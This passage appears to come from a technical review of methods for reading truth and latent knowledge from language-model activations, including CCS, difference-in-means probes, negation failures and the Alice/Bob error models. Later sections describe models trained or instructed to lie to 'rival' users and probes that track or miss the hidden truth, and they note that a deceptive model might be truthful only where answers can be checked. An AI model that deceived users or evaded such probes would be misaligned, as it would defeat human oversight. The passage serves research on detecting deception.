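When the distraction was random words, cluster normalisation recovered more than half of the gap between chance and the probe trained with labels. It also outperformed ordinary centring on five other models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. When the distraction was Alice's opinion, it helped CCS about as much but made almost no difference to the top principal component. The opinion was a smaller problem to begin with. With ordinary centring, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were near chance on the reviews, but only a few had learned Alice's opinion. On other models, the opinion often distracted the probes, though less than it had on Chinchilla.

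The method needs the shared part of each pair to contain no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues report that this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. It could fail with film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review and the model may represent its sentiment while reading it. If the clustering algorithm separated the positive reviews from the negative ones, "positive" would be the correct answer to every question in the first cluster. Centring within that cluster would then remove the information about which answer is correct, just as ordinary centring does when every correct answer is "Yes".

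Cluster normalisation did not make the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On CommonClaim, it changed the accuracy of CCS by at most one point under each of the three prompts and did not change the accuracy of the top principal component. Laurito and colleagues also state that the method cannot separate a model's knowledge from that of a character the model simulates. If a model represents whether a human would believe each text, that feature, like truth, takes opposite values in the two texts of a pair. Averaging the pair cancels both features, so the clusters do not depend on either, and normalisation leaves both in place.

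## Finding a truth direction with labelled statements

Researchers can train a probe on statements labelled true or false to avoid many of the distractions that mislead CCS. A random inserted word such as "Banana" has little effect, because it appears about equally often in true and false texts and so doesn't help the probe match the labels. But people can only label statements they already know to be true or false, and other properties may match the labels on those statements just as well as truth does.

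### Two directions from the same labels

The simplest supervised method, difference in means, subtracts the model's average activation on false statements from its average activation on true ones. The main alternative is to fit a probe to the labels by logistic regression. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) pointed out that the two methods can give different directions when the model represents another feature along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction.

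Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to a statement's activation if the statement is true and subtracts (1, 0) if it is false. The model also adds (2, 2) if the statement is about a large city and subtracts (2, 2) if the city is small. The last two columns give each activation's score, computed as before by multiplying the activation with a direction.

| Statement | Activation | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
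|---|---|---|---|
| True, large city | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, small city | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, large city | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, small city | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the model's truth direction. With a threshold of 0, this direction misclassifies two of the four statements. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which ignores the size of the city and classifies all four correctly, even though it is not the direction along which the model represents truth.

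Marks and Tegmark used the difference in means, δ, to edit activations and to classify new kinds of statements. To classify statements like those in the training set, they used the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how activations vary within the true group and within the false group. They proved that logistic regression finds this direction, given unlimited data, if both groups have normal distributions with the same covariance.

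### Editing a statement's truth value

To find out where a model stores a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 a prompt that ended with a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", so they read and edited activations there.

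They tested each direction on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, a topic absent from all the training sets. They added the direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how much this changed the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treated an edited false statement as it normally treats a true one, or the reverse.

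| Training texts | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
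| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark used four training sets of true and false statements, including two about the sizes of numbers. With these sets, the difference in means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. Its advantage was large on the 13-billion-parameter model but mostly small on the 70-billion-parameter one. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how strongly its direction will affect the output.

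EleutherAI later offered a theoretical explanation. Suppose the model's later layers compute their own truth score from the activation, using weights β that researchers do not know. If this score predicts the researchers' labels better than a constant guess, β·δ must be positive. Otherwise true statements would score no higher on average than false ones, and for the usual convex losses no such predictor beats a constant. Adding δ therefore always raises the model's score, and no other direction has this guarantee. The table shows how much the score changes for four possible β in the cities example.

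| Model's weights β | Adding (2, 0) | Adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | +2 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | +2 | +1 |
| (1, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | +2 | −1 |

The proof covers only the worst case and assumes that the model computes its score linearly. The size of the edits may also explain part of the result. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. This scaling makes the logistic regression vector shorter the further its direction is from the difference in means. In the example, (1, −1) has a length of 1.4, compared with 2 for (2, 0).

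The results for probable and improbable text are harder to explain. These texts were not factual statements, and differed only in whether they ended with the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. The difference in means between the two groups still often changed the answers about Spanish words considerably. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among those statements, so the experiment can't separate their effects well. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because the right translation remains likely even after "does not mean". Probes trained on probable text did worse than chance on some datasets with a negative correlation, which suggests that the probes trained on true and false statements were detecting more than probability.

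### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already shown in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe can easily learn something other than truth. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probe, which is a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, and trained it on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b. The training statements covered subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and hardly any contained "not". The table gives the results for the fourth-last layer.

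| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

The probes in the first two columns had not trained on the subject they were tested on, so they did carry over to new subjects, but they did clearly worse than guessing on negated facts. Accuracy remained low in the last column, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had added the affirmative versions of the test statements and the other subject's negations to the training set. CCS reached at most 57 percent accuracy on pairs of statements and negations, usually because it detected the "not" despite centring.

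More negations in the training set would probably have helped, but Levinstein and Herrmann argued that the underlying problem would remain. Researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence, and the true ones are usually also commonly believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. Researchers can add examples that separate truth from some of these properties, but not from all of them without including statements they cannot label. If some labels are wrong, a probe for common belief may fit the labels better than a probe for truth, as the human simulator did in the vault example.

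Marks and Tegmark saw signs of such a competing feature in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, true statements about cities separated from false ones along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and then aligned. The early layers may represent how closely two words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true.

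### A second direction for polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for all statements. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. They approximate an activation as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

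where μ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

If t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, s), then s is the strength of the second direction relative to the first. With μ removed, a true affirmative statement has the activation (1, s) and a false one has (−1, −s), so the difference in their means points along (1, s). A true negated statement has the activation (1, −s), so its score along this direction is 1 − s², and a false negated statement scores s² − 1.

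| Strength s | True affirmative | True negated | Score of the true negated statement | Result on negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 | Correct |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | No better than chance |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −3 | Reversed |

If the training set contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the true ones average (1, 0) for any value of s, because the second coordinate cancels. The answer word cancelled in the same way in labelled pairs where "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often.

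Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions, t_G and t_P, from statements on six topics and their negations, using layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. On topics left out of training, t_G was accurate for both kinds of statement, while t_P was accurate for affirmative statements and almost always wrong for negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third major direction. But after they removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. The model therefore also has features that match truth only within one topic. To reduce the influence of these features, they used the same number of statements from each topic.

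They then built a classifier that uses an activation's position along t_G and a separate estimate of the statement's polarity. When both were trained on balanced data, the classifier was no better than logistic regression on new topics, with 93.9 percent accuracy against 94.5. It did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. On statements containing "and" or "or", it scored 75.1 percent against 70.2. On 104 of the model's own replies in role-play scenarios, 49 of which were lies, it scored 95 percent against 79.

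### Limits by layer, task and instruction

The two-direction account was based mainly on one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true statements of that kind from false ones almost perfectly. On the negations of those statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers were accurate on negations too.

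The changing strengths of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10 percent. Variance grows with the square of strength, so this corresponds to an s of roughly 2 in the table above, where the reading is reversed. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounts for about 33 percent, and by layer 16 t_G is stronger. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property. If so, a researcher who reads the right layer may need no negations in the training set, at least for simple facts.

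Harder tasks exposed a different limit. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that require a model to combine facts or calculate, such as these:

- two facts: a sentence claiming both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany.
- counting: "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."
- arithmetic with one, two or three operations: "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48."

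At layer 25, probes trained on single facts worked well on negations and on pairs of facts, but poorly on counting. The difficulty began with lists of three cities. With two, the model can just check whether both are in the country, and a probe trained on two-city statements was almost perfect on them. The same probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on those lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the correct count, but not along the same direction. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also did much worse on problems with two or three.

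The prompt also affected the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions from the two versions were almost perpendicular, and in some layers probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the version with the question. Adding the question also made some directions more general. On simple facts, the average AUROC of probes trained on one-step arithmetic rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and probes trained on two-step arithmetic improved from weak results to 0.96. Starting with a meaningless phrase, "Green table running bright", changed the directions less and did not bring the same improvement.

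Some of these failures may come from the model rather than the probe. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer the harder questions, and if it could not work out a sum, its activations might not encode whether the stated answer was true. The harder statements were also longer, and none of the four models had more than 9 billion parameters.

### When a direction counts as a belief

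A direction can separate true from false statements without representing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock predictions are always wrong. Someone who reverses his predictions can make perfect forecasts, but the uncle does not believe these forecasts or use them when buying stocks.

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers proposed four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, and said that each is a matter of degree (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024).

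| Requirement | What it means | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly correct on questions whose answers the model should know | Other properties coincide with truth on the statements people can label |
| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and probability, and do not change when a sentence is reworded | Many features other than truth are coherent |
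| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | A feature such as common belief could also work across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write | Researchers do not understand the model's overall computation well enough to test this fully |

Accuracy is a criterion because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should sum to one. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects for which they have no labels.

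Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model that recommends an umbrella in the rain might recommend a newspaper instead after researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If so, the model was probably using that representation. Beliefs are harder to test this way than grammar, because their effect on behaviour also depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that tries to deceive people benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest model does.

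The directions described above meet these requirements only in part. They are accurate on simple facts, and coherent under negation if researchers choose the right layer or training set. The results on counting and arithmetic are evidence against uniformity, although Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a better method, such as one that reads different layers for different kinds of statement, could restore it. The edits by Marks and Tegmark are evidence that the model uses such a direction, but they only changed whether it labelled translations "TRUE" or "FALSE", and edits using a direction taken from probable text had some of the same effect. Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors in *Did you lie?* and concluded that current ones cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

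Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained to predict the next word could have beliefs, which some researchers doubt, because tracking the truth could be a means to that goal. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth because it was useful. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one way this could happen. They trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so that recognising a false statement helped it predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements linearly. Experiments with pretrained language models supported this explanation.

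### When a probe beats the model's own answers

If a probe answers more questions correctly than the model does, the model may seem to know answers it does not give. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the answer the model rated more probable with the answer from a linear probe trained on labelled question-answer pairs. They also took a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities. The accuracies for GPT-J were as follows.

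| Dataset | Model's output | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues distinguished three ways in which a probe can come out ahead:

- Confabulation: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. If the output gives a wrong answer a probability of 95 percent and the probe gives the right one 52 percent, the probe counts as correct but hardly knows better.
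- Heterogeneity: the output and the probe are each better on different questions, and the probe is better on more of them.
- "Deception": the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept this term from earlier work and did not mean that the model intends to deceive.

Of these, only the last, "deception", resembles a model that knows the answer and writes something else. It was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. It was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. When a well-calibrated method gives answers a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them are right. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but GPT-J's output was reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

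On SciQ, taking a weighted average of the probe's output and the model's own output raised accuracy by almost 2 points over the probe alone. This could not have happened if the probe had already recovered all of the model's knowledge, so it is further evidence against the simple picture of a model whose output conceals its knowledge.

The comparison also favoured the probe, which had trained on many labelled examples while the model answered without any. Liu and colleagues therefore gave GPT2-XL extra training on correct question-answer pairs. Its output then beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. On CREAK, where the probe had led by 12.4 points, the output now led by 4.0. The original model may still have had latent knowledge, since the extra training may have taught it to state answers that it already represented. Both models are old and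 weak by current standards, and each experiment used only one prompt. On CREAK, the output without extra training was barely better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues thought that a better prompt would probably change the pattern of disagreements substantially.

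## Reading knowledge when the context favours a false answer

Researchers can separate the truth from a model's own answer with a counterfactual context, which is text that pushes the model towards a false answer while the facts stay the same. Sometimes the same probe can read the correct answer whatever the context makes the model write. Mallen and colleagues call what the probe reads in these cases context-independent knowledge.

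### A misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues made an early attempt at this test by putting seven short questions with absurd answers before each prompt. For example, one answer is that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, and another is that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that continues the pattern should then answer the real question wrongly too. The table shows accuracy without and with the prefix, with the models' answers calibrated.

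| Model | Model's own answers | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% → 65.6% | 62.1% → 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% → 75.5% | 78.5% → 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% → 59.2% | 61.7% → 61.2% |
| T5 | 58.8% → 56.0% | 71.5% → 73.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 83.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% → 88.2% | 77.6% → 75.0% |

With the prefix, UnifiedQA's answers became 9.5 points less accurate while CCS improved slightly, as one would hope. But the prefix hardly lowered the accuracy of the other models' answers, and it raised the accuracy of two of them. On DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than the model's own answers did.

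It is also unclear whether the falsehoods caused the drop. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse just because the prompt was unusual. They did see some imitation of the false prefix on film reviews, where it moved probability from "positive" and "negative" to irrelevant words, including many numbers. Several of the absurd answers in the prefix were also numbers. Giving probability to irrelevant words is a failure to follow the task, which is different from favouring the false answer.

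The result also depended on which part of the model the activations came from. The UnifiedQA figures for CCS come from the encoder, which processes the question. In the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers.

### Models that err for Bob

Extra training gives researchers much firmer control over when a model is wrong. Mallen and colleagues trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each one answers correctly for Alice and makes a systematic error for Bob, as in the addition problems described earlier. In other datasets, Bob assumes that a region's largest city is its capital, or calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. These mistakes are plausible, so Alice and Bob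 still agree on many questions.

The probes were trained only on Alice's contexts, then tested on whether they gave the correct answer in Bob's. In the hardest version, they were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

An AUROC alone is hard to interpret here, because even Bob's answers contain some information about the truth and even the model's best knowledge is incomplete. Mallen and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered:

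(AUROC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe that has learned to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's contexts. A probe that tracks Bob's errors therefore scores about 0, and one that recovers everything the model can tell Alice scores about 1. For hard questions the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe's AUROC 0.79:

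(0.79 − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.76

The reported value is 0.75, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The next table compares the methods on this measure.

| Method | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | Fitted on everything, tested on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 | |
| Difference in means | 0.76 | 0.69 | |
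| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The first two methods read one activation at the end of the prompt. The contrast-pair methods use the activations for both possible answers, which improved the supervised probes in both tests. All the methods recovered at least half of the gap when trained only on Alice's contexts, so the activations in Bob's contexts contained information about the correct answer, in a form similar enough to that in Alice's contexts for the same probes to read.

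The last column counts against Burns's suggestion that researchers train CCS on the questions they want answered. When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS on both characters' questions, easy and hard, it recovered only 0.15 of the gap, even though they used correct labels to choose which direction meant "true". CCS may have picked up the character's name, which is a prominent feature in the mixed data, much as the probes of Farquhar and colleagues picked up Alice's opinions.

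CCS did have the advantage that it rarely switched to following the model's output, and its performance on Alice's easy questions predicted its performance on Bob's hard ones well. Supervised probes could be nearly perfect on Alice's questions and then do either well or badly on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues suggested that a supervised method with the same tendency as CCS would be ideal.

The results behind the averages are uneven. In the datasets on capitals and authors, the models barely learned Bob's error, so the floor and the ceiling are nearly equal and dividing by the gap between them magnifies small differences. The method with the best average scored 0.92 on the reviews but −1.03 on capitals, where the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93.

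### Layers and wording

The supervised probes mostly kept tracking the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers some of them followed the model's output instead. A researcher without labels for Bob would not see this, so Mallen and colleagues chose the layer using only Alice's data. They took the earliest layer whose advantage over chance was at least 95 percent of the best layer's. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its advantage is 0.40, and the rule picks the earliest layer with an AUROC of at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88.

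The later layers still contained information about the truth in Bob's contexts. A probe trained on correct labels in those contexts had an AUROC of about 0.862 in the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice. So when an Alice-trained probe failed on Bob's contexts in the later layers, it was using a direction that no longer matched the truth, although a better direction existed.

Varying the prompt wording hurt the unsupervised methods most. The main experiments used one prompt template per dataset, but Mallen and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on a mixture of at least ten templates that differed in style and grammar. With the mixture, the recovered gap fell from 0.67 to −0.01 for CCS and from 0.59 to 0.06 for the top principal component, but only from 0.87 to 0.83 for logistic regression on contrast pairs. When they placed the varied text in a common frame that ended with a question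 about whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered to 0.52 and the principal component to 0.64, but logistic regression on pairs fell to 0.65.

Mallen and colleagues also tested whether the probes could be used to flag answers that may be unreliable, without supplying better ones. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on a new question fell from that pattern. The best versions of this method, which needed no examples of Bob's behaviour, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

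These models are an easy test case in one respect, because the training that taught them Bob's errors also taught them the correct answers for Alice. Knowledge acquired in some other way might be harder to read. Mallen and colleagues also point out that a deceptive model might answer all questions using a single process that matches the truth only when people can check the answer. A probe trained on checkable questions could learn that process and fail wherever the process gives false answers.

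### Two targets with the same labels

In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to write. Mallen and colleagues acknowledged that their training labels therefore matched both the correct answer and the model's output. Their probes mostly tracked the correct answer, but probes that tracked the output would also have fit the labels.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity in a simpler game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. The prompt assigns a new pair of letters to 0 and 1 in every trial to stop the model from associating one symbol with each value.

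The proof has two steps:

1. For allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal. A probe trained to predict one receives exactly the same activations and labels as a probe trained to predict the other, so they are the same probe.
2. For rivals, the two are always opposite. If the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for truth, it ranks the same pair wrongly for the prescribed answer, so its two AUROCs sum to 1, counting ties as half.

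For instance, suppose the probe scores two rival trials with a bit of 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a bit of 0 at 0.5 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs, 0.6 against 0.5, is in the right order for truth, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. More data from allies cannot show whether the probe tracks truth or the prescribed answer, because the two labels are identical in ally trials.

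The proof does not settle how a particular probe will classify rivals. The arithmetic is the same as in Bürger and colleagues' account of affirmative and negated statements. A difference-in-means probe computed from ally trials classifies rivals correctly if the model represents the prescribed answer more weakly than the truth, and gets them backwards if the model represents the prescribed answer more strongly. A probe could therefore work in a middle layer and fail near the output, where the model's representation of what it will write is likely to be stronger.

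### Training the probe on both contexts

The remedy is to include rival trials in the training set, labelled with the true bit. With equal numbers of ally and rival trials, the prescribed answer cancels out of the difference in means, just as polarity did. Jayabahu tested both kinds of training on models that had been trained with rewards to deceive rivals, and on models that had only been instructed to do so. The AUROCs below are for the final layer.

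| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first three ally-trained probes ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. The last column rules out that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth, though the score of 0.006 alone might suggest it. In these models, the ally-trained probes had an AUROC of 1.000 at some earlier layers and reversed only later, which fits the pattern Mallen and colleagues found. Mistral gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, so about half of its answers were false by coincidence. Its probe did not reverse, although the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the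 truth.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the mixed training set was about twice as large. The bigger practical problem is that the mixed set requires examples in which researchers know the model is deceiving, and they may have none for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may also have read a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model must work out the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was at chance until layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas probes could read a stated bit by layer 4. Simple copying would not explain that delay. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version. Directions from the first version also transferred poorly to the second, with AUROCs as low as 0.282.

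Reading the truth from the model's activations did not make it possible to restore truthful answers. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. On an instructed version, the ally-trained direction was worse at detecting the truth than the mixed direction but changed the answers more.

Comparing prompts by training a new probe for each can mislead researchers. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. A single probe trained on a reference wording had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across all the wordings. Probes trained separately for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some wordings invert the representation of truth. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the separately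 trained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. A probe's perfect accuracy in honest contexts is therefore little assurance that it will be accurate in dishonest ones.

### When the context should change the answer

In all these tests, the context did not change the correct answer, so a probe that followed the context was wrong. But the truth of many statements does depend on context. "The children are wet" is neither true nor false until something establishes which children it refers to, and a description of four children playing in water is a good reason to accept it.

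Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how probes respond when such a premise comes before a statement. They took descriptions of pictures from SNLI and school science questions from EntailmentBank. Each contrast pair called the same statement "correct" in one version and "incorrect" in the other. The premise either supported or contradicted the statement, and the premise too could be called correct or incorrect. Other versions had an unrelated premise, a premise made of random characters, or no premise.

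Errors were measured relative to the premise effect, which is how much an affirmed premise changes the probe's probability for the statement. If the probability is 0.5 with no premise and 0.9 after a supporting one, the effect is 0.4. The table illustrates four kinds of error with invented readings.

| Change to the premise | What should happen | Reading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | No change from 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 |
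| Unrelated sentence | Hardly any change from 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Called incorrect, if the model should trust the text | No rise above 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 |
| Called incorrect, if the model should trust its own view of the premise | The same 0.9 as before | 0.6 | 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 |

The last two rows assume opposite rules for how the model should behave. If the model trusts the text, a premise that the text marks as incorrect should no longer support the statement. If the model already has its own belief about the premise, marking it as incorrect should make no difference. No probe can satisfy both rules when the premise has an effect. A fifth measure counts premises that move the probability in the wrong direction.

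The average probabilities for a difference-in-means probe on Llama-2-7B were as follows. Each row is for the layer with the best accuracy.

| Data and training | No premise | Support, affirmed | Support, called incorrect | Contradiction, affirmed | Contradiction, called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
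| Pictures, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Even probes trained without premises responded to them. Schouten and colleagues looked for layers where a probe was accurate but ignored the premises, and apparently found none. So in these models, researchers could not get a reading of the statement alone just by choosing a different layer.

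On the science questions, calling a premise incorrect brought the probability back to about 0.5, as expected if the model relies on the text. On the picture questions, it made little difference. A description that the text had just called incorrect still raised the probability that the children were wet to 0.79. The model has never seen the picture, so it cannot be using its own knowledge of it, and the probe may be responding to related words such as "water" and "wet".

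For probes trained without premises, random characters and unrelated sentences often moved the probability about as much as a relevant premise did, giving errors close to 1. Training with premises reduced these errors to roughly 0.4–0.8 on Llama-2-7B.

Schouten and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions when it draws inferences. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" without changing the text. The probability of statements that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted statements rose. This suggests that the model partly relies on a premise's position along the direction when it assesses what follows from the premise. A comparison of two versions of another model, OLMo-7B, suggests that training a model to follow instructions makes it more inclined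 to accept premises as the text presents them, at least in later layers.

### False claims about familiar facts

Cases are harder when a model already has an answer and the context offers a different one. It can be reasonable for the model to follow an encyclopedia on an obscure question but unreasonable on the capital of France. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) added false claims to questions that models had answered correctly, and varied the source of the claims.

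They read the model's activations without a probe. They let the model reason about the question, copied activations from its reasoning into a neutral prompt that asked for a description of something, and checked which answer the description named. The score is the share of activations that yielded the true answer minus the share that yielded the false one, so it is negative when the false answer is more common.

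| Added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with advice to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with advice to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

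The context therefore changed what the model represented while it reasoned, as well as what it wrote. A more reliable source had a stronger effect, which is sensible in general, even though the claims here were false. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified the answer the model had not chosen, its preference moved in the intended direction in 67 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance.

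They use "belief" to mean a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model treats it as true. A model processing a claim about New York has to represent New York, so a negative score does not show that it no longer represents Paris. Their definition is weaker than Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, which also require accuracy and coherence.

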